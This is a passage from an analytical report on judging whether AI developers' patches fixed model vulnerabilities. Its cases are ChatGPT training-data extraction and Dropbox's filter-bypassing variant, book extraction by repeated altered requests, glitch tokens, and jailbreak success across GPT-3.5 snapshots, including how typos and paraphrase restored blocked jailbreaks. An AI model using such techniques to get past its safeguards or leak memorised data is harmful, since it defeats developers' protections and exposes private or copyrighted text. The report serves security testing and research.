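The date of OpenAI's first change is also unclear. Engadget cites the researchers as saying the patch came on 30 August, but in the paper that is the day they told OpenAI about the leak. Dropbox's account places the start of OpenAI's filtering before the paper's release in one passage and after it in another. If the filter was running before 28 November, news coverage of the paper cannot have prompted it.

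### The gap that Dropbox found

Dropbox, the file storage company, uses OpenAI's models in some of its products. Its security engineers had been studying how ChatGPT responded to repetitive input since April 2023. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) report what happened when they tested OpenAI's new protection.

On 4 January 2024, the API rejected a request of the form described in the paper. The engineers then found, partly by luck, that the API still accepted a related form. On 8 January, a request of this related form made GPT-3.5 produce text from a software manual, and the next day a similar request made GPT-4 produce a passage from the Bible. Nasr and colleagues had reported that requests of this kind never caused a leak.

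The evidence for memorisation is good, though it falls short of the 2023 paper's standard. The GPT-3.5 output shared more than 100 tokens with the manual across four sentences. The longest match within a sentence was 43 tokens, slightly below the 50 that Nasr and colleagues required but well above the 25 that they found could occur by accident. The Bible passage closely but not exactly matched one modern edition, and it did not appear on every attempt. Many web pages quote the Bible, so the passage revealed nothing private. It still looks memorised, and the engineers could not get the same wording by asking GPT-4 to quote the verses.

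Dropbox reported the results on 24 January. OpenAI asked for a ninety-day embargo and soon confirmed that both were training data extraction vulnerabilities. By 29 January, OpenAI's API was also rejecting the related form. OpenAI let Dropbox publish on 19 March, before the embargo was due to end. Dropbox is the only public source for the confirmation, but it is a customer with little to gain from inventing it, and it published with OpenAI's consent.

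OpenAI said nothing about the patch in November 2023, so outsiders could not tell whether it had retrained the model, changed its settings or put a filter in front of it. The January tests largely settle this. The API rejected the published form of the request but passed a close variant to the model, which then diverged and output memorised text. OpenAI had therefore added a filter that recognised the form of the published request, and both weaknesses remained in the model.

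Nasr and colleagues had explained the leak by memorisation and divergence, and had predicted that other inputs would exploit them. The tests showed that a different form of request could also produce word-for-word text from the web, even in a different model. There would have been no reason to expect this if the leak had been a quirk of one form of request, so the result is much better evidence for their explanation than OpenAI's decision to block the demonstration.

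None of this shows what OpenAI believed about its first filter. The company may have thought the filter was sufficient because it had read in the paper that related requests were harmless, or it may have meant the filter as a stopgap while it worked on something better.

The wider January filter raises the same doubt as the earlier one. OpenAI introduced the block five days after the report, which is enough time to extend a filter but very little time to retrain and test two large models. Breitenbach and Wood also describe the change as an update to the filtering. OpenAI confirmed the finding and patched it twice, but there is still no sign that it removed the memorised text.

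### Another way to the same memorised text

A year later, most of the original team published an expanded version of their work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They write that OpenAI has patched their particular attack but that "the general problem of divergence" remains.

The new paper adds a second attack, developed in late 2023 and early 2024, which used OpenAI's service for customising its models. The attack does not use repetitive requests, so a filter against those would not affect it. In tests on GPT-3.5, passages that matched the nine terabytes made up 0.08% of the output before customisation and up to 16.9% after it. For GPT-4 the figures were 0.6% and 11.4%. The researchers thought this attack would be harder to patch unless OpenAI made significant changes to the service.

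Such a result is evidence only about the weaknesses the attack relies on. The customisation attack relies on memorisation but not on divergence, so its success shows that the memorised text was still in the models and could still be extracted, but not whether the models still diverged. Dropbox's variant relied on both weaknesses, so it gave evidence about both.

The team also tried the repetitive request on Gemini 1.5 Pro, from a model family that Google released after the 2023 paper had made the attack public. The model diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the tokens in the divergent text belonged to passages the team could match, and these came from 23 documents. Because this earlier Gemini model leaked training data in a similar way, memorisation is a plausible explanation for the 2026 episode, in which a later Gemini model printed what looked like a stranger's blog post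 and email addresses. But the test also shows that a model can diverge often and recite very little, so strange text alone is weak evidence of a leak.

### Jailbreaks with an unlimited supply of variants

Dropbox had to find its variant, but Zou and colleagues, who generated their 2023 jailbreaks automatically, could produce new ones at will. They therefore expected only their exact strings to stop working.

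The team told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about its work only days before publishing, according to Metz (2023) in the New York Times. It published some of its strings and held others back to limit misuse.

The prediction soon came true. WIRED reported that each company had introduced blocks against the attacks in the paper. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, then sent the magazine new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard. "We have thousands of these," he said. Fast Company Middle East published the same account but took it from WIRED, so it is not independent confirmation.

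Outsiders learned almost nothing about the weakness when the published strings failed, because everyone expected them to fail whether or not the companies had found a deeper fix. The new strings were informative because the companies had not seen them. A researcher who plans to test a future patch can set some working variants aside before reporting, as long as the developer receives enough detail to understand the weakness.

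The security firm Radware found a comparable gap in ChatGPT's protection against leaks of users' private data. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, an OpenAI restriction had closed one route for such leaks, but another stayed open until OpenAI fixed it on 16 December 2025, 81 days after Radware reported it.

### A correction that stopped the variant too

In all these cases the first patch was incomplete. In at least one published case, a correction stopped both the original attack and a variant, but the researchers made the correction themselves, on open models whose workings they could examine.

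In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), Yona, Shumailov and colleagues tried to explain why repetitive input makes models diverge. They worked mainly with Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and saw similar patterns in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral. As a language model processes text, it assigns a weight to each earlier token, a process called attention. Models give the first token an unusually large share of attention, which seems to help them write fluently.

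The researchers traced the habit to two steps. The model's first attention layer marks the first token in the text. A single neuron in a later layer reacts to the mark by adding very large values to the model's internal representation of that token, which makes the following layers attend to it.

Long repetition disrupts the first step. Yona and colleagues proved that, as the number of repetitions grows, the model's representation of the last repeated token approaches the one it would have if the token stood alone. The first layer then marks tokens in the middle of the text as if each were the beginning. These tokens attract far too much attention, and the output goes wrong. When the researchers switched off the responsible neuron, the abnormally large values shrank.

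Nasr and colleagues had guessed something similar in 2023. Developers join many documents for training and put a special marker between them, and the model learns to ignore the text before the marker. The team suspected that repetition had the same effect, making ChatGPT start afresh as if on a new document.

Because Yona and colleagues knew the cause, they could design a variant of the attack that did not depend on exact repetition. They pointed out that this variant would get past a defence aimed at repetition. They then built a correction aimed at the mechanism itself, which greatly reduced the divergence caused by both the original attack and the variant without harming the model's performance on other tasks.

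This variant's failure is much more convincing than the failure of one that an outsider tries on a closed model. The researchers knew the variant could work because they had seen it work before the correction. They had also derived it from the cause of the fault, whereas someone guessing at variants may pick ones that never relied on the weakness. And they could look inside the model to check whether the abnormal values remained.

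Even so, the correction addresses only one of the two weaknesses in the ChatGPT case. It makes a model less likely to diverge but does not delete anything the model has memorised, so an attack that does not need divergence could still succeed. The experiments also do not show that OpenAI or any other developer has applied the correction to a commercial model.

### Memorised books and the number of attempts

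Commercial models were still reproducing training data two years after the ChatGPT leak. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to get four of them to output copyrighted books (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). In their best runs with the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% of the text almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. These figures are not a ranking, because the settings differed between models. Most runs with other books recovered 10% or less.

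The researchers informed the four developers on 9 September and waited ninety days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the disclosure, though they may not have accepted the finding. On 9 December the procedure still worked on some of the systems. By then Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat product, so anyone looking for the fault there would not have found it. Developers regularly retire old models, and there is no evidence that this removal was connected to the report.

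GPT-4.1 was the most resistant model, and its results show how easily a tester can give up too early. Gemini and Grok complied without a jailbreak. For Claude and GPT-4.1, the researchers used a program that tries altered versions of a request until one succeeds. In the Harry Potter runs, it succeeded on attempt 258 with Claude and attempt 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

If one altered request in 5,179 succeeds, there is about an 82% chance that the first 1,000 all fail. A careful tester who stopped there would most likely have reported that GPT-4.1 was not vulnerable. A single run gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and the refusal does not show whether it had memorised the rest of the book.

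Incomplete protection may still be worth having. In the same runs, an attacker needed about twenty times as many attempts with GPT-4.1 as with Claude and got one chapter instead of nearly the whole novel. To find out whether a patch made an attack harder, testers should therefore compare success rates and the amount leaked before and after the patch, as well as look for one variant that works.

### What a working variant proves

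One working input that relies on the weakness is enough to prove the patch incomplete, because no such input would work if the developer had removed the weakness. This is true however few inputs were tested, and even if the developer has said nothing about the patch.

A successful variant shows that a patch is incomplete only if the tester confirms that the output is the failure in question. Nasr and colleagues confirmed this by matching text, but The Decoder's reporter could not. The test must also take place after the patch and on the system that the developer patched. The divergence on Azure matters to Microsoft's customers because it shows that the copy of the model there was still exposed, but it does not prove that OpenAI's fix to its own API was incomplete.

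The variant must also rely on the same weakness as the demonstration, and this condition is the hardest to check from outside. Suppose a developer patches a leak of training data, and a tester then gets the chatbot to reveal a stranger's phone number. If the chatbot found the number by searching the web, the tester has discovered something else, and the patch may be sound. A tester who calls an input a variant is assuming a theory of why the demonstration worked. If that theory is vague, almost any later misbehaviour can be mistaken for proof that the developer failed to fix the original fault.

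### What failed variants leave open

Failed variants support the claim that the weakness is gone, but they cannot prove it. In the ChatGPT case, Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from gpt-3.5-turbo, gave the model the beginning of each and checked whether it supplied the next 50 tokens. It did so for only 3.5% of them. Yet the model had recited every one of these passages earlier, so the text was certainly in it. A related OpenAI model with less training as a chatbot, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, completed 75% of the same passages.

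The standard test for memorisation had been just as misleading. The researchers prompted gpt-3.5-turbo with random snippets from Wikipedia until they had 50 million tokens of output, and only 0.02% of it belonged to passages they could match. With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the share was at least 0.85%. Training the model to behave as a chatbot had hidden the memorised text without removing it. A patch made through further training could hide a weakness in the same way, and variants that resemble ordinary use would then fail to reveal it.

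Failed variants are stronger evidence of a repair when they differ more from one another. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider thinks the developer is equally likely to have repaired the weakness or only filtered the demonstration, and that any one variant has a 30% chance of getting past a filter. If the outsider tries five independent variants, the probability that a filter stops them all is 0.7^5, or about 0.17. A repair would certainly stop them all, so if all five fail, the probability of a repair rises from 0.5 to 0.86.

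If the five variants are so alike that a filter catches either all of them or none, they count as one test, and the probability of a repair rises only to 0.59. Testing a variant with a different form could help, but testing fifty more of the same type would not.

A useful set of variants therefore starts close to the demonstration and moves further from it. Small changes of wording show whether the developer blocked one exact string. Inputs that take a different form but should trigger the same fault show whether a filter matches the general shape of the request, and Dropbox found a gap with inputs of this kind. The set should also include harmless requests that look like the demonstration. If the system rejects those as well, a filter is probably responding to their appearance, and the failed variants may never have reached the model.

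Variants that the tester tried before the patch are more useful than new ones. If an input worked ten times out of ten in March and fails ten times out of ten in June, something has changed. An input that was first tried in June and fails might also have failed in March.

A variant can also stop being a useful test once a researcher reports it, because the developer can block that specific variant, as OpenAI did with Dropbox's within five days. Its later failure is then no more informative than the failure of the original demonstration. The next test needs a variant that the developer has not seen, and each round of reporting and filtering leaves fewer easy ones to find. An outsider who runs out of ideas will see the same results as one testing a complete repair.

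## Glitch tokens and confirmation from open models

An outsider who knows what causes a fault can predict where else it should appear instead of guessing at variants. This is how researchers came to understand glitch tokens, the vocabulary entries that make a model behave oddly. The fault apparently vanished from ChatGPT in February 2023, but outsiders could keep studying it in open models, which nobody had patched.

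### How a glitch token arises

A developer sets the tokenizer's vocabulary before training the model. Most developers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. It adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, then repeats until the vocabulary is full. Any string that is frequent enough in the sample gets its own entry, however useless it is. The vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share has 50,257 entries, and several are the usernames of people who counted upwards together on a Reddit forum, some posting tens of thousands of numbers.

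Training then gives each entry a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The training text usually differs from the sample and may contain hardly any of the forum pages or log files that filled it. In many models, a token's input vector gets useful updates only from text that contains the token, so the vector of an absent token stays near its random starting value or shrinks towards zero. The model also learns never to output the token, because it is never the correct next token. When a user types the string, the model receives a vector it hasn't been trained to interpret and often can't write the token back.

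Outsiders can rarely inspect the sample of text used to build a model's vocabulary, but the makers of StarCoder2, an open model for programming, published theirs. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several of StarCoder2's under-trained tokens to a single document, which repeated a long run of dummy text to show how long a variable name can be in Java.

### The discovery in GPT-2 and GPT-J

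In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, who were working in an AI safety research programme, sorted the token vectors of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters. GPT-J is an open model that other developers built with GPT-2's vocabulary. The researchers expected the token nearest the centre of each cluster to be a typical member, but they kept getting the same few strange strings, including usernames, variable names from computer games and code from shopping websites.

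Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that glitch tokens lay near the centre of the vocabulary. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), they report that this was true of GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, but that in the largest GPT-2 the tokens tended to be as far from the centre as possible. One explanation they offered was that the tokens' vectors had barely moved from their starting values, which may differ between models.

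They also tested whether the models could copy the tokens. After three examples of copying, GPT-J reproduced only 17 of 85 strange tokens, but all 100 ordinary words and all 100 random strings of letters and digits. The smallest GPT-2 copied 18 of the 85 and the largest copied 43, while both copied at least 82 of 100 in each comparison set. Since the models could copy random strings, the odd appearance of the strange tokens can't explain the failures.

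OpenAI had not published GPT-3's vectors, but the shared vocabulary let the researchers try the same strings on it. They asked one GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, then gave ChatGPT the few thousand that seemed to cause trouble. The second test narrowed the list to 374 tokens, and they judged 133 of these "truly weird". When asked to repeat one username, ChatGPT answered "distribute". The GPT-3 model replied with evasions, insults and unrelated words, and its answer to the same request sometimes changed even at temperature zero.

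### The apparent patch of February 2023

Rumbelow and Watkins published their finding on 5 February. On 14 February they added that ChatGPT "appears to have been patched" but that they could still get very strange behaviour in the OpenAI Playground, a web page where developers try out models directly.

The Playground result showed that the original finding was still reproducible and that the change was limited to ChatGPT, but it could not show what OpenAI had changed. The February Playground tests used older GPT-3 models, so those models' failures did not show whether the model behind ChatGPT still had the weakness. OpenAI could have filtered the strings, retrained the model or replaced it. When GPT-3.5 leaked training data later that year, reporters could compare copies of the same model on two services.

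There is some evidence for a replacement. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, on 13 February the company updated the model on its free plan "in order to serve more users". It also made a faster version, formerly called "Turbo", the default for paying users. OpenAI does not appear to have commented publicly on glitch tokens, and the release notes from those months never mention them.

The timing is weak evidence that OpenAI was responding to the finding. The notes list changes to ChatGPT's model on 15 December, 9 January, 30 January and 13 February, or about one every 20 days. If updates arrived at random at that rate, there would be about a 36% chance (1 − e^(−9/20)) of at least one in a nine-day period. Not every update would have removed the fault, and the one on 30 January didn't. But ChatGPT's symptoms had been changing before anyone published the finding. Over a few weeks,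 its answer to one username went from "Followers" to "406" to nothing.

### A new vocabulary

An unrelated change of tokenizer would explain the disappearance. In March 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* offered developers gpt-3.5-turbo, which, like GPT-4, uses a new vocabulary of just over 100,000 tokens. Most of the old glitch strings have no entry in it, so the tokenizer splits them into shorter pieces that appeared often in the model's training data and that it can process normally. Such a switch would stop most of the demonstrations from working even if nobody at OpenAI had heard of the finding.

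The shared name suggests that ChatGPT's "Turbo" version already had the new vocabulary in February, but the release notes don't mention the tokenizer or explain what changed in the free plan's model. Rumbelow and Watkins had no reason to suspect a new vocabulary at the time, since they expected even GPT-4 to keep the old one.

Most of the old glitch tokens no longer caused trouble after the change, but at least one still did. In June 2023, Goodside (2023) showed that GPT-4 misread the string " davidjl", with a leading space, as "jdl", "jspb" and other fragments. GPT-4 could still write the string when the user supplied it in pieces, so it had no difficulty with the letters themselves. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, pointed out that the string has its own token, probably because of a Reddit user who posted 163,477 times on the counting forum.

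This exception is informative because Rumbelow and Watkins had already published " davidjl" as a glitch token. If OpenAI had repaired each token on their list in GPT-4, it should have caught this one. A general change of vocabulary explains the pattern better, since it would fix only the strings that were dropped from the vocabulary.

The new vocabulary also brought new glitch tokens. Yedidia (2023), in *SmartyHeaderCode*, searched 2,000 of the vocabulary's entries and found some that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mishandled. Fell (2023), in *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 “Unspeakable” Glitch Tokens*, then checked another 28,000, leaving out those made only of spaces or punctuation. He asked the free version of ChatGPT to repeat them in lists of about 200 and retested any that it missed. He listed 49 that it had difficulty repeating, although it could repeat some with enough coaxing. ChatGPT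 therefore had the same kind of fault three months after the apparent patch, but with different strings.

### Checking the cause on open models

These searches showed that the fault had returned, but not that a lack of training caused it. Land and Bartolo, who worked at the AI company Cohere, tested that explanation by estimating from a model's weights how little training each token had received. In most models they used the length of the token's input vector, which tends to be close to zero for a neglected token. Some models use the same vectors for input and output, and for these they measured

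distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

where e is the token's vector and u is the average vector of tokens known to be unused. A distance near zero means that the token's vector points in the same direction as those of the unused tokens.

Land and Bartolo checked these estimates on OLMo, an open model whose developers supplied counts of how often each token appeared in training. The estimates closely tracked the counts for both common and rare tokens. They then gave OLMo repetitive prompts that make it very likely to output a normal token, and counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 met this standard, and 175 of those were among the 993 ranked most suspect based on the weights.

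If a mismatch between two bodies of text causes glitch tokens, a model with a borrowed vocabulary should have more of them. Land and Bartolo's results fit this:

| Model | Origin of its vocabulary | Tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | Built from the collection used to train the model | 14 of 993 tested |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | The same vocabulary, but different training text | 178 of 993 tested |
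| GPT-2 XL | Built for GPT-2 | 67 of 999 tested |
| GPT-J 6B | Borrowed from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 tested |
| Phi-2 | Borrowed from GPT-2 | 103 of 999 tested |

Pythia and OLMo make the best comparison because they are about the same size and have almost the same vocabulary. The GPT-2 comparison is rougher because its suspected glitch tokens came from a different measure.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests the cause more directly by changing only how the text is divided into tokens. For each glitch token, the method searches for a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string and substitutes it before the model reads the input. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average across ten open models, so the models could usually handle the string once it was no longer a single bad token.

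Tang and colleagues define a glitch token as any vocabulary entry that a model fails to repeat, spell or count the characters of. By this standard, 12% to 20% of each vocabulary is faulty. Land and Bartolo used a stricter test and typically found 0.1% to 1%, so the higher figures don't show that the problem has grown. Some of the failures may also have little to do with scarce training data.

The method also lets developers patch glitch tokens without retraining the model or replacing its vocabulary. An outsider would see the demonstration stop working, though the untrained vector would still be in the model. The only visible trace might be a higher token count, because each substitution can add as many as eight tokens. Deleting the rules that create the glitch tokens works badly. When the researchers tried this on Qwen3.8-27B, the share of faulty tokens rose from 11.9% to 12.7%, because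 some normal words are built from the same pieces.

### From open models to closed ones

Several open models use or extend the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Land and Bartolo could take suspect tokens from the open models and test them on OpenAI's. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens. GPT-4o had another new vocabulary, and the researchers found new glitch tokens there too, including phrases that apparently came from Chinese advertisements.

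They found a similar pattern in Anthropic's models. The published tokenizer for Claude 2 contained long tokens that were parts of even longer ones, which suggested that the shorter ones rarely occurred alone. Some of these caused trouble in Claude 2.1, but none seemed to in Claude 3, whose tokenizer had apparently changed.

OpenAI has since made such comparisons easier. In 2025 it released an open model whose tokenizer, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. Outsiders can therefore inspect vectors for a vocabulary very close to that of closed models. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) used these vectors to argue that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. A reader objected that a vector's length depends on several factors besides the training data. This objection matters less for glitch tokens, because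 a researcher can type a suspect string into the closed model and see whether it fails.

Without such a test, strange output is easy to attribute to the wrong cause. Tang and colleagues cite Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) as evidence that glitch tokens persist in Claude Opus 5. But the input Hruss describes is a short, unfinished request in ordinary English, and he thinks Claude was filling in the missing part. Odd vocabulary entries can also have opposite causes. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens to too few appearances in training, but attributes clusters of objectionable tokens in a small Qwen model to too many.

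Researchers also can't explain every odd behavior in a closed model by studying open ones. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of the GPT-3 model's replies to glitch tokens contained "newcom", a fragment of "newcomer". GPT-2 and GPT-J did not do this, and without GPT-3's vectors the two researchers could not find out why.

Even so, the case for the general explanation was good before the apparent patch. Suppose a reader was already 95% confident, based on GPT-J's results, that a lack of training was the cause. If the disappearance was 1.5 times as likely under that explanation as under the alternatives, it should have raised the reader's confidence only to about 97%.

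The disappearance became more useful once outsiders knew that the vocabulary had changed. The strings that lost their entries generally stopped causing trouble, while " davidjl", which kept its entry, kept causing it. That is good evidence for the mechanism, but it depended on knowing what had changed, which a silent patch normally hides.

Glitch tokens were unusually easy to study in this way because open and closed models often share a vocabulary. Companies do not share their safety training to the same extent, so a jailbreak that depends on one company's training may have no close counterpart in an open model.

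## Repeated tests of jailbreaks across model versions

Researchers who can't study a jailbreak on an open model can often compare two versions of the closed model. Developers usually keep an old snapshot available for some months after they release its successor. If a researcher sends the same attacks to both many times, in the same week and from the same account, and only the new snapshot refuses, chance and account restrictions are unlikely explanations. The pattern of refusals also gives clues about what the developer changed.

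Most published comparisons of this kind date from 2023 and 2024 and cover GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has released many models since, so those success rates are out of date, but the reasoning behind the tests still applies.

### The same prompts on three snapshots

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Most were long passages, such as instructions to play a character who ignores rules, that a user pastes in with a forbidden question. The researchers grouped prompts with similar wording into communities and selected 55 from the 11 main ones. They tested each prompt five times with each of 390 questions that OpenAI's policy did not allow its models to answer, for a total of 107,250 trials. The questions covered 13 areas, such as fraud, malware and legal advice, with 30 questions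 in each. Another language model judged whether each response answered the question directly.

The researchers compared the GPT-3.5 snapshots of March, June and November 2023. They also tested 129 prompts from smaller communities.

| Snapshot | No jailbreak | Average of the 55 prompts | Best of the 55 | Average of the 129 lesser-known prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 |
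| June 2023 | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 |
| November 2023 | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 |

The success rate without a jailbreak is high because some of the questions are fairly innocent. The March snapshot answered 97% of the plain questions about political lobbying but fewer than 1% of those about fraud.

Little changed between March and June. In November, the average success rate of the 55 prompts dropped by 85%, and 39 of them worked less than 10% of the time. Chance can't explain such a large drop over so many trials.

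### The harmless-question test

The November snapshot of GPT-3.5 answered 42% of questions on forbidden subjects when the researchers just asked them, but only 10% when they added a jailbreak prompt. OpenAI doesn't seem to have simply made the model stricter about those subjects, because then it should also have refused more of the plain questions.

Shen and colleagues then took jailbreak prompts that no longer worked and replaced the forbidden question with harmless ones, such as what 1 + 1 equals. GPT-3.5 still refused. Since the new questions were harmless, the text around them must have triggered the refusal.

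Any tester can use a harmless question in this way, and the response helps to separate three explanations for a failed jailbreak:

| Response to a harmless question inside the jailbreak prompt | Likely reason that the forbidden question failed |
|---|---|
| A normal answer | The model or a filter recognises the forbidden subject |
| A refusal | The model or a filter recognises the jailbreak prompt |
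| A muddled or irrelevant answer | The model can't carry out the prompt's instructions |

The researchers also reworded the prompts by translating them into Chinese and back, having a model paraphrase them, or adding random typos. Average success rose from 0.103 to between 0.269 and 0.388, depending on the method, so the best method recovered about half of what the prompts had lost. Typos in 10% of the words raised the highest success rate for any prompt from 0.477 to 0.857. These gains may be slightly inflated, because it took seven to ten rewordings on average to beat a prompt's original score, and the best of several tries scores higher partly by luck.

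A typo or paraphrase barely changes a prompt's meaning, so if OpenAI's safeguard had responded to meaning, it should have caught most of the reworded prompts too. A safeguard that responds to the prompts' form would explain why rewording helped, why harmless questions failed and why plain questions did as well as before.

The safeguard was probably more than a list of famous prompts, because the success of lesser-known prompts also fell, by 74%. Three of those still worked more than 80% of the time. Changing 1% of the words, about four in an average-length prompt, restored some of the lost success. A safeguard that OpenAI had developed from a large collection of public jailbreak prompts might well behave like this, recognising many prompts but only when they closely resemble the examples.

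A change aimed at forbidden subjects leaves a different pattern, which GPT-4 seems to have shown earlier that year. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June snapshots 100 sensitive questions and labelled the answers by hand. With a popular jailbreak prompt, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June. Without the prompt, the share it answered also fell, from 21% to 5%, so it had become more reluctant in general. GPT-3.5 still answered 96% of the jailbroken questions in June, which fits Shen and colleagues' finding that its defences hardly changed before November.

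### Why the safeguard is only a hypothesis

Based on their results, Shen and colleagues "hypothesize" an undisclosed safeguard. They were right to be cautious, because their tests suggest what the safeguard responded to but not how it worked.

OpenAI could have trained GPT-3.5 to refuse familiar jailbreak prompts instead of adding a filter. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B, an open model. It answered 39% of forbidden questions when they were asked plainly, but at most 2% with any of three popular handwritten jailbreak prompts. The developer's filters don't apply when people run an open model themselves, so these refusals came from the model's weights.

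The jailbreak prompts themselves may also have caused some refusals. In Shen and colleagues' tests, one prompt made GPT-3.5 play a character with a single narrow purpose. The model then declined, in character, to write campaign emails that it wrote when asked directly. Such a character might also decline to do arithmetic. Trying the harmless question on the June snapshot too would show whether the refusals were new.

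A jailbreak that succeeds less often than plain questions is also weaker evidence of a patch than it looks. In Takemoto (2024), *All in How You Ask for It*, handwritten jailbreaks got answers to 45.6% of forbidden questions from Google's Gemini Pro, while plain questions got answers to 55.9%. Takemoto attributes the gap to the prompts, many of which people had written for GPT-3.5. A prompt written for another model can therefore do worse than a plain question even if nobody has blocked it, so the conclusion about GPT-3.5 rests more on the harmless-question test.

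### Old attacks and new ones

Takemoto used the same 390 questions and the same three snapshots of GPT-3.5, but compared existing jailbreaks with newly generated ones. The existing jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection, with 24 handwritten prompts for each question. At least one of the 24 worked for 77.2% of the questions in March, 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. To generate the new jailbreaks, a program had the model itself rephrase each question in milder terms, with up to 25 tries. These worked for more than 80% of the questions on every snapshot.

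OpenAI had therefore made GPT-3.5 better at resisting jailbreaks that were already public, but a method that generated new ones worked about as well as before. Zou and colleagues had predicted a similar result for their automatically generated strings.

This is still weaker evidence of an incomplete repair than a close variant would be. Takemoto's program changes the wording of the question, whereas most of the handwritten prompts change the role the model plays. OpenAI could have repaired the model's weakness to role-play but not a separate weakness to mild wording. Rephrasing can also change a question's meaning, and a judge may then count an answer to an easier question as a success.

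The two studies' figures are not directly comparable. Shen and colleagues averaged over prompts, so their figure fell sharply when most prompts failed. Takemoto counted a success if any one of 24 prompts worked, so a few surviving prompts could keep that figure high. In Takemoto's tests, the November snapshot answered only 34.4% of the plain questions within 25 tries, while Shen and colleagues recorded an average of 41.6% over single tries. Extra tries can only raise the rate, so the judges or model settings must also have differed.

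Takemoto's comparison also helps to locate the change. Takemoto used the November snapshot to judge the answers, so the tests probably took place after its release. The handwritten prompts still worked better on the March and June snapshots than on the November one. A filter covering OpenAI's whole API would have blocked them on all three, so the change was probably in the November model itself or in a filter attached only to that model.

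Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Over Time*, found a broader improvement using a different set of questions and three programs that generate jailbreaks. The November snapshot refused more often than the June one, with and without a jailbreak. This conflicts with Shen and colleagues' steady results for plain questions and with Takemoto's results for new attacks. Different questions and judges may explain the conflict, or OpenAI may have made more than one change. They also found that the next snapshot, from January 2024, resisted jailbreaks less well than the November one, so a tester can't assume that a later version keeps an earlier improvement.

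A model can also become more likely to refuse forbidden questions asked plainly while becoming easier to jailbreak. In a revised version of their paper, Liu and colleagues report this for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. It refused plain forbidden questions more often than its two predecessors but resisted generated jailbreaks less well. Someone who tested only plain questions would have judged it the safest of the three models.

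### When an alias moves to a new snapshot

In a study later published as JailbreakRadar, Chu and colleagues repeated a range of jailbreaks every two weeks on two OpenAI aliases, `gpt-3.5-turbo` and `gpt-4`. They saw a sharp drop in success on GPT-3.5 on 16 February 2024, the day OpenAI moved the alias from the June 2023 snapshot to one from January 2024. Handwritten prompts and most attacks that encode or translate the request largely stopped working. Jailbreaks generated by three programs, GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, remained fairly effective.

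The `gpt-4` alias pointed to the same snapshot throughout, and its results hardly changed. This makes it unlikely that the researchers' methods or accounts caused the drop on GPT-3.5.

Every week, Liu and colleagues gave the same aliases ordinary tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive. When the GPT-3.5 alias moved to a new model version, accuracy fell noticeably on three of the five tasks and rose on another. These tasks served as control prompts, and their results showed that the change affected much more than jailbreaks.

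The replacement model behind the alias carried a January date, so a jailbreak report sent in early February could not have prompted its development. A researcher who sent such a report and retried the jailbreak on the alias three weeks later could easily have mistaken its failure for a response to the report.

Aliases can also hide when a change first happened. The GPT-3.5 alias skipped the November snapshot, where Shen and colleagues found the refusals, so its users could not have seen them before February. Two careful testers, one using the alias and the other the snapshot, could therefore have dated the loss of the same jailbreak three months apart. To avoid this, testers should request each snapshot by its full name where the developer allows it, and record the model name that the API returns.

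Chu and colleagues also tested the attacks against several known filters, including Prompt-Guard, a small open model that detects jailbreak prompts. It cut the success of handwritten prompts to almost nothing but lowered TAP's only from 0.64 to 0.59. The results on GPT-3.5 split in a similar way after the alias moved. But Prompt-Guard also stopped GPTFuzz, which builds its attacks from handwritten prompts, while GPTFuzz kept working fairly well on the January snapshot. If OpenAI was using a filter of this kind, it was less thorough than Prompt-Guard.

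After 16 February, success rates on the new snapshot kept changing slightly, and Chu and colleagues suspected further small updates. But each test used only 160 questions with one answer each, and some of the programs could generate different attacks each time, so chance could shift a success rate by several points. Distinguishing such shifts from small updates requires statistical monitoring.

### Changed behaviour and changed capability

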